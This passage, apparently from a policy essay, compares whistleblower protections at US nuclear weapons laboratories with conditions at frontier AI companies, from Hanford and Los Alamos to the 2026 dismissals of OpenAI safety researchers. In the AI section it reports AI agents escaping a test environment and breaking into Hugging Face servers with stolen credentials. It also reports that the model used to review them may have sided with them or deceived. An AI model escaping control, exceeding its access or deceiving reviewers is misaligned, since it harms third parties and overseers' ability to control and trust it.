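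The burden of proof favours the employee, but other parts of the rule don't. Employees who lose must pay their own costs, and they can't use the department's missed deadlines to overturn a decision. The rule doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, and it excludes anyone who improperly revealed classified information while raising the concern. Everyone who decides the case works for the department that pays the contractor.

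The two federal laws let employees take complaints outside the Energy Department. Under the Energy Reorganization Act, an employee has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department and can go to court if it hasn't decided within a year. Under the 2013 law, a pilot programme until Congress made it permanent in December 2016, complaints go to the Energy Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The employee can sue if the department refuses relief or takes more than 210 days. Employees generally have to choose between these laws and Part 708, which is closed to anyone pursuing the same facts under another law.

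A lost security clearance is harder to challenge. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Later rules allow inspectors general to examine claims that an agency took away a clearance in retaliation, but a weapons designer may be unable to work during the review.

An employee who just wants someone to look at a problem can go to an employee concerns office. The department runs some of these offices and contractors run others, and the department can pass a concern about a contractor to that contractor. The differing professional opinion procedure, which the department first set up for safety disputes in 2006, is more formal. A manager must answer the employee's technical argument in writing, though the employee doesn't get a veto. A written answer would have suited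 the Oak Ridge researchers who doubted emergency cooling in 1971.

### What GAO found in 2016

The best review of how these procedures worked is *Department of Energy* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigated Woodruff's complaint under its earlier name. GAO investigators analysed 87 whistleblower case files and interviewed officials at headquarters and at ten of the largest sites.

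The department had commissioned independent reviews of whether contractor employees felt free to raise concerns. These reviews, whose methods GAO considered sound, found problems. Many contractors had also assessed themselves, often with poor methods, and had reported a more open atmosphere than the evidence supported. Some of their surveys had response rates as low as about 5%, which contractor officials partly blamed on employees' doubts about anonymity. If frightened employees don't respond, the results will make a site look more open than it is. POGO's *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers* quotes one contractor employee who told GAO, "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them."

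The department had issued only two violation notices to contractors for retaliation in 20 years. GAO learned of cases in which officials did little or nothing after contractors intimidated employees, so the low number may not mean that retaliation was rare. In one case, a subcontractor lost its work after reporting safety concerns. In another, a contractor dismissed Sandra Black, allegedly for cooperating with GAO's review. Black had run the employee concerns programme at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina.

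GAO also thought employees would struggle to use Part 708 without a lawyer. In one case, the Department of Energy dismissed a complaint as too vague. The employee supplied more detail on appeal, but the department treated it as a new version of events and rejected the appeal. The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals now publishes a guide for people without lawyers, which includes a sample complaint.

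Diane LoFaro, who helped lead the review, told the Center for Public Integrity that the main problem was allowing contractors to "self-assess how open their environment is". The advocacy group Hanford Challenge (2016) considered GAO's proposals too weak because they relied on the department to reform itself. The group wanted punitive damages and direct access to jury trials.

In 2024 Senator Charles Grassley complained that three of GAO's six recommendations were still open. GAO now lists four as implemented, including one met by a 2017 rule that lets the department fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety. GAO closed a fifth without full action. The department has only partly carried out the sixth, which called for routine, independent measurement of whether employees are willing to speak up. The four completed recommendations changed orders, policies and enforcement procedures,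 but those changes don't show whether employees became less afraid.

### Walter Tamosaitis and the Hanford waste plant

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for nuclear weapons and stores about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. The Energy Department hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and URS was Bechtel's main subcontractor. Walter Tamosaitis, a URS engineer, managed research and technology for the project.

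Tamosaitis worried that the mixers in the plant's vessels wouldn't keep the waste moving. Plutonium might then settle and start a chain reaction, or hydrogen trapped in the sludge might explode. Some vessels would sit in sealed rooms too radioactive for anyone to enter, so engineers could hardly fix a mistake once the plant started.

In mid-2010, Bechtel was trying to close the mixing question by a deadline that affected its fee. Tamosaitis circulated a list of about 50 unresolved problems. Bechtel's project manager wrote to URS that "Walt is killing us", and on 2 July Tamosaitis lost his place on the project. URS moved him to a basement office and gave him little work. The companies denied retaliating. They said his assignment was already ending and that he had sent an offensive email about the project to outside consultants.

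Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress had created in 1988 to give independent advice on safety at the weapons sites. The Board interviewed 45 witnesses and studied about 30,000 pages of documents. In June 2011 it found that the project's safety culture was flawed and that department and contractor managers had discouraged technical dissent, especially when it threatened the schedule or the budget. The department disputed some of these findings but accepted the Board's recommendation to fix the culture. In early 2012 the department's own safety office reported that many people on the project were still reluctant to raise concerns.

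The personal dispute took much longer. Tamosaitis complained to the Labor Department, waited a year without a decision and sued. A trial judge ruled against him, and URS laid him off in October 2013. In 2014 a federal appeals court revived his case against a URS company and held that he was entitled to a jury trial. AECOM, which had bought URS, settled before trial in August 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

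The technical concern fared better than Tamosaitis did. In 2012 the department halted construction of the building that would hold the vessels most in doubt, and it later ordered full-scale mixing tests. It also redesigned the project so that the less radioactive waste could bypass that building. Hanford made its first glass from tank waste in October 2025. Other experts had also doubted the mixers, so Tamosaitis doesn't deserve all the credit for these changes.

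Disputes over the treatment of critics continued after the Board's criticism. URS dismissed Donna Busche, the plant's nuclear safety manager, in February 2014. Busche said it was retaliation for raising safety concerns, while URS blamed her conduct.

### James Doyle's article

James Doyle had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years as a specialist in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In early 2013 the journal *Survival* published his article "Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons?", which he had written in his own time. The laboratory's reviewers had cleared it as unclassified, but a few days after publication, and after a congressional aide asked about it, officials decided it contained classified information. The laboratory docked his pay and restricted his clearance, then dismissed him in July 2014.

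Los Alamos said the dismissal was a layoff caused by a lack of money in his field and unrelated to his writing. Laboratories do lay people off when programmes shrink, and the 17 months between the article and the dismissal are consistent with that explanation. The reversal over classification is harder to explain innocently, since the laboratory had already approved the same words. To apply Martin's double-standard test, it would help to know how the laboratory treated colleagues with similar funding who had not written a controversial article.

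Part 708 fit Doyle's case poorly because he was arguing for abolishing nuclear weapons, not reporting a violation, a specific danger at a site or gross mismanagement. The exclusion for classified information could also have worked against him, although the classification was itself in dispute. The rule would therefore do little to protect scientists like those who signed Szilard's petition.

### Losses that no complaint records

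In August 2011, workers in the plutonium building at Los Alamos placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction and give anyone nearby a lethal dose of radiation. No chain reaction started, but the workers had broken the limits that criticality safety specialists set to prevent one.

By 2013 nearly all of the laboratory's criticality specialists had left. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2017 that they had been frustrated by careless practices and by managers who seemed to put production first. In June 2013 the director, Charles McMillan, paused most work in the building, and some of it did not resume for more than three years. The laboratory described the pause as a voluntary precaution and maintained that its operations were safe.

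These departures would not have been recorded through any of the channels in the table, because a specialist who leaves for a better job has no retaliation to report. But the people who left were the best able to say when a task was dangerous, and the consequences of losing them became visible only with a shutdown. The shortage may not be over. In a July 2026 letter to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) wrote that the department "often struggles to maintain sufficient expertise" in criticality safety. The department had missed a January deadline for its annual report on the subject.

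In July 2024, current and former Fermilab staff, supported by a few senior physicists, published a report accusing managers of mishandling serious misconduct, tolerating retaliation and running projects badly. Most of the contributors were anonymous, which protected them but made their claims harder to check. Fermilab responded with general assurances about safety and conduct, and no outside body has published findings on the individual allegations.

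After the complaint, a new contractor took over Fermilab in January 2025, and the director, Lia Merminga, stepped down the same month. But the complaint cannot have caused the Energy Department's decision to open the contract to competition, which the department had announced in January 2023 after giving the old contractor poor marks. The new contractor also included the two partners that had run Fermilab since 2007, the University of Chicago and a consortium of universities, along with two companies.

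### Did corporate managers make people afraid to speak?

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006, when a company formed by the university, Bechtel and two other firms took over. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson argued in "The Assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory" (2011) that this change, after years of political attacks over security, had badly damaged the laboratory. The annual management fee rose from about $8 million to as much as $79 million, and much of it depended on meeting the government's targets. Gusterson thought that managers began to care more about these targets than about science, and that employees became more reluctant to raise problems.

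The Hanford case and the accounts of why the criticality specialists left Los Alamos both support part of this argument. At Hanford, Tamosaitis presented his list just as Bechtel was trying to meet a deadline linked to its fee. Gusterson had interviewed weapons scientists for years and knew their complaints well, but nobody measured how willing they were to speak before and after 2006.

Critics of the older culture thought it was too relaxed. In 2004, when the university still ran Los Alamos alone, the director, Pete Nanos, stopped nearly all work after a laser injured a student's eye and two classified disks seemed to be missing. Nanos blamed scientists who thought the rules did not apply to them. The disks had never existed, and the physicist Brad Lee Holian argued in *Physics Today* that the laboratory's accident record was no worse than those of similar institutions. The shutdown cost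 well over $100 million.

University management did not reliably protect critics either. In November 2002 Los Alamos fired Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, two investigators who had reported theft and weak financial controls. The university rehired them as consultants after the case became a scandal, and later paid Walp $930,000 to settle his claim. The university also managed Livermore during Batzel's treatment of Tamplin and Woodruff.

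Changing the contractor may therefore help less than changing what the contractor earns money for. A large fee for meeting a deadline gives managers a reason to resent anyone who reopens a technical question, but Batzel had no such fee and still discouraged objections. In 2014, a drum of waste burst in an underground repository because Los Alamos had packed it with the wrong absorbent. The department replaced the company running the laboratory in 2018 with a contractor made up of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the nonprofit Battelle. No comparable before-and-after study shows whether the new contractor's employees speak more freely.

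### The protections in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) would have made 21 groups of regulations, including Part 708, lapse after one year unless the department extended them. Seven other groups, including the rules on worker health and classified information, would have had five years because of their importance to safety and security. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the department withdrew the measure on 9 July after critics objected, but an identical proposal was still pending. If Part 708 lapsed, employees could still use the federal laws, but the department might lose its power to fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety, because those fines enforce the ban in Part 708.

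The inspector general's office lost its leader in January 2025, when President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) adds that the office lost about 30% of its staff. It said that restructuring had limited the effect on its work. Two of its reports give these figures for whistleblower cases:

| | April–September 2025 | October 2025–March 2026 |
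|---|---|---|
| Opened | 37 | 33 |
| Closed | 79 | 43 |
| Closed with an investigative report | 2 | 1 |
| Closed by letter | 77 | 42 |
| Still open at the end | 51 | 41 |

Only 3 of the 122 closed cases, or about 2.5%, ended with an investigative report. This percentage doesn't measure how often complaints succeed, because a letter can close a case for many reasons, including that the complaint was outside the office's authority. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) shows that investigators substantiated one allegation of retaliation in the later period. The department was still reviewing that case when the report came out, so the employee did not yet have a remedy.

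NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump* counted 45 new cases in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 5 the year before. The increase may reflect more retaliation, more willingness to complain or a change in how the office counts. The last explanation is worth considering because the office already had 93 cases open in April 2025, even though NOTUS counted only about 13 opened in the previous 18 months.

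The Safety Board is in a worse position. It should have five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that it fell to two in January 2025, too few for the quorum it needs to make formal decisions. GAO warned that a single member would be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The Board fell to one member, Patricia Lee, when Thomas Summers's term ended in October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Board had also caused some of its earlier troubles. Reviewers had found its members badly divided, although by 2025 it had fully addressed 36 of 41 recommendations for improvement.

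The staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board then began losing access to information. The Board (2026) told Congress in January that the department had not formally refused any request but had been slow to respond. While the Board's staff waited five months to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada, officials conditionally approved an exemption from the fire rules. The department's experts had concluded that such an exemption was not technically justified.

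By July, the department had explicitly refused eight requests. The Board told Congress in a letter that its access problems were the most significant in its history. Officials had withdrawn safety reports and excluded the Board's staff from meetings they had attended for years. The officials argued that some of the material concerned internal decisions or facilities outside the Board's authority. In an April letter to the energy secretary, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that some officials also said the department did not have to respond while the Board lacked a quorum. The Board replied that the law lets it judge for itself what information it needs.

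The public can also see less, because the Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it and the department discussed how to review them for sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The dispute over access was continuing in late November, according to Neugeboren's (2026) report from Nevada, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

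Workers can still bring concerns to the Board. After employees questioned the quality of safety parts at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, the Board investigated and in October 2025 identified 19 possible improvements. The department missed the April 2026 deadline for its response. In 2011 the Board could follow its Hanford investigation with a formal recommendation, which the energy secretary had to accept or reject in public. It cannot issue one about Pantex because it now has only one member.

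## Do the same patterns appear in frontier AI companies?

Although weakened, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board still has a legal right to information from the Energy Department. The United States has no comparable federal board for frontier AI companies, the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Outsiders learn about the safety of those models mainly from what the companies publish, from reviewers they invite, and from employees who talk.

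### How a company differs from a national laboratory

Investors own these companies, and several of the companies compete for the same staff. California, where most of them are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A critic can therefore move to a rival company, an option that a warhead designer does not have. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within weeks he joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees.

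Employees also own shares in the company, which vest gradually, and those who leave usually lose their unvested shares. Publicly calling the company's product dangerous may also lower the value of the shares they keep. Livermore's scientists never had this problem because the laboratory had no shares.

AI companies protect most of their secrets through contracts and trade secret law, rather than through classification as weapons laboratories do. An AI researcher can usually describe a danger in general terms without risking prison, but may be fired or sued for revealing details.

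### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. After the press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their vested shares.

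The next month, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the 13 were anonymous, as The Hill reported, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Engadget lists their four demands:

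- no retaliation against employees who raise safety concerns
- an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public
- a culture of open criticism
- no agreements that stop people from speaking about risks.

Some company policies changed. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticize the company, and said former employees were free to raise safety concerns. But companies can rewrite these policies, and ordinary confidentiality agreements remained.

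### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, to investigate. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the work. They describe their terms in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment,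 though OpenAI supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work and questioned nine researchers.

OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could examine and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had requested. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers kept the right to say whether it had removed anything important, and reported that it had not, except where noted.

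Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent", and they had much more access than outsiders normally get. Fortune (2026) reports that they published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, which they had not seen in advance. But the review did not cover safeguards, so it could not have resolved an OpenAI employee's doubts about them.

The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They had too much material to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Some copies of that model had taken part in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues warned that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. A different company's model might have caught errors that GPT-5.6 Sol missed.

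### A letter that executives signed too

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted a way to slow down if necessary, but did not call for an immediate pause.

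Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. Worry about AI was clearly no longer an unorthodox opinion at either company. But signing a letter that company leaders have also signed takes much less courage than the anonymous signers needed in 2024. It also does not show whether an employee could safely object to a particular model or launch.

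### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) describes his supporters inside Anthropic as key staff.

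Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told *Scoop* that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value (Mills, 2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticized both companies, so it is hard to see his warning as an attempt to help one at the other's expense.

He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. His warning was therefore a forecast by someone who knew the work well, rather than a disclosure of something the company had done. Nobody can yet check it the way engineers could check a faulty circuit board at Sandia.

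On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. He blamed a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later, according to Associated Press' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The other former insiders on the witness list were Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had worked at Google DeepMind. The companies also sent witnesses, who stressed the companies' commitment to safety. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited other employees to come forward, openly or in confidence.

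Coxon used his departure to draw more attention to his objection, whereas the authorities made Joseph Rotblat hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos. Coxon lost his unvested shares by leaving, but he would also have lost them if he had left for a better job. That loss could still discourage others from leaving, especially those with more shares to lose.

His resignation got politicians' attention. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that it had largely motivated talks among senators of both parties about an AI safety bill. Yet five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus, with President Trump still opposed to regulation. In late September Trump signed an agreement that largely leaves the companies to police themselves.

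### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom worked on safety. They gave their accounts on X and in a joint letter published on 8 October. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describe what each says happened:

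| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason the employee reports hearing | Employee's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for the METR and Redwood review | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and work with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
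| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She opened an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal |

Korbak said he received no details and nothing in writing. The three also denied telling a news outlet about problems with monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside reviewers less access, and said their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

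OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it shared with reporters, OpenAI wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and would keep working with outside evaluators.

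By 9 October OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. An employer may have good legal reasons to keep such details private, so OpenAI's silence does not show that it was lying. But nobody outside the company can apply Martin's double-standard test, which requires knowing whether OpenAI treated the three more harshly than colleagues who had made similar mistakes.

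Both accounts could be partly true. Employees whose job is to share information with outsiders have many opportunities to share too much, and a manager who dislikes their views could enforce the rules more strictly against them. Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees later assigned to help METR have a reason to share less.

OpenAI had faced earlier disputes of this kind. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He said the document was a harmless set of notes on safety, and that managers had also objected to his memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over the security concerns. In January 2026 it fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which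 she denies. They point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

### Which laws protect AI workers?

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law. Employees can already report fraud against investors to the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. Newer measures try to fill this gap:

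| Measure | Status | Whom and what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act |
| European Union whistleblower directive, as extended by the AI Act | Applies to breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through their work |
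| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Proposed | Employees and contractors who report violations, security weaknesses or a failure to respond to a substantial danger |

The California law sets a high threshold for a catastrophic danger, which it defines as a material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who can investigate or correct it. The burden of proof is the same as in the rules for nuclear workers. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

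METR is not on the law's list of recipients for protected disclosures. An employee in California who told a manager about a catastrophic danger could qualify for protection, but the law would not directly protect that employee for telling a private evaluator. It also offers little protection to a software engineer who does not work on safety, even if that engineer finds the problem first.

The European rules protect more kinds of workers. They also protect people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time. But the rules cover only reports of breaches of the law, so they may not protect an employee who fears a danger that the AI Act does not address.

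The federal bill would cover dangers that are not yet illegal. It would let employees complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, much as nuclear workers can, and would stop companies from using employment contracts to take away these rights. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen and pass such protection.

### The case for a single project

Some people think the problem is having several competing companies, and want one project to replace them. Aschenbrenner made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He predicted that the American government would take charge of the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that no private company should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.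 In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

A merger could also help with safety. Companies that no longer feared losing customers to each other could spend longer on testing, and their researchers could share results they now keep from competitors. This would address Coxon's main complaint, that pressure to race forces companies to cut corners.

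Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed an international version in a December 2024 essay on a "CERN for AI". Countries and companies would pool their resources in a civilian effort to develop AI safely, securely and for everyone's benefit. Its computers would not all have to be in one place. He presented the idea as needing more work, particularly on how to persuade companies and governments to join.

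### Forethought's doubts

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the best-known case against centralization. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine three effects:

1. **Racing.** A merger would end competition between the American companies, but it might alarm China and make the international race more intense.
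2. **Security.** One project would have fewer sites to defend and more government help. It would also be a more attractive target, and a government could require better security from separate companies.
3. **Power.** The few people in charge of the only project could gain enormous power over everyone else, while several companies can limit one another.

They tentatively conclude that centralization would be a mistake, mostly because of the third effect. The first two could count for or against it. Their conclusion seems right where dissent is concerned. Korbak, Balesni and Wang can look for work at several rival companies, and those rivals also give outsiders another source of information about the newest models' capabilities. A single project would remove both, and dismissing a critic once could keep them out of the whole field.

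The argument is weaker if the companies already behave alike. Coxon criticized two of them for the same race, and moving from one to the other had not solved his problem. Having several possible employers does more to protect a critic's income than to protect the public from a mistake that all of them are making.

### What the historical comparisons leave out

Supporters of a national AI project cite the Manhattan Project because it brought together scattered scientists and produced a working bomb in about three years. But the government started that project when there was no nuclear industry to take over. AI companies already own the computers, employ the experts and sell their models to the public, so merging them would be much harder politically and legally. Soviet spies also obtained the bomb's design despite wartime secrecy, which delayed corrections within the project.

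Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise another objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Groves could hide his factories, at least from Germany and Japan, but a modern project would need huge data centres that rivals could see from space, and China might respond with sabotage.

The Manhattan Project also shows that a race can continue after its original purpose is gone, since almost everyone except Rotblat stayed after Germany was out of the running. The people in a single AI project founded to beat China could likewise find reasons to continue at full speed after they had a safe lead.

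CERN is a more peaceful model for an AI project, but the differences between the two may matter even more for dissent. CERN publishes its discoveries, and nobody can turn one like the Higgs boson into a weapon or a product. It also cannot dismiss most of the physicists who use its collider. An AI project that had to protect dangerous models would probably employ its scientists directly and restrict what they could publish. It could still have two teams work separately, as CERN does, but both would need enough computing power to test each other's claims.

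Hadshar and William MacAskill, also at Forethought, have suggested Intelsat as a model. Founded in 1964, Intelsat was an international organization that ran communications satellites and gave its members votes based on their investment. The United States initially held about 61%. Intelsat shows that a leading country can share control without giving up its lead, but communications satellites could not help the largest shareholder dominate the others, as advanced AI might. Its voting system was designed to settle disputes between countries, so it offers little guidance on what to do when an engineer disagrees with all of them.

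### Formal dissent inside one project

Plans for a single project deal more with ownership and security than with employees who object. The demands in the 2024 letter could partly fill this gap, since an anonymous route to a regulator would be at least as useful in a government project as in a company. The regulator would have to be separate from the department running the project, or it would have the same conflict of interest as the Atomic Energy Commission.

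The State Department offers another model. It created its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats disagreed with the Vietnam War. Employees can send an objection to senior leaders, whose staff must reply, and the rules forbid retaliation. In July 2021 about two dozen officials at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. The message reached Secretary of State Antony Blinken, and Kabul fell a month later. Members of Congress did not see the message until 2023, after a committee threatened to hold Blinken in contempt.

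A similar channel would get an AI researcher's objection to the head of the project and produce an answer. To judge that answer, someone outside the chain of command would need permission to read the objection, enough expertise to understand it, and access to the model. METR had some of that access at OpenAI because the company agreed to provide it. In a single secret project, the government would also decide which outside experts received security clearances, and it could deny clearance to every reviewer who had criticized the project.
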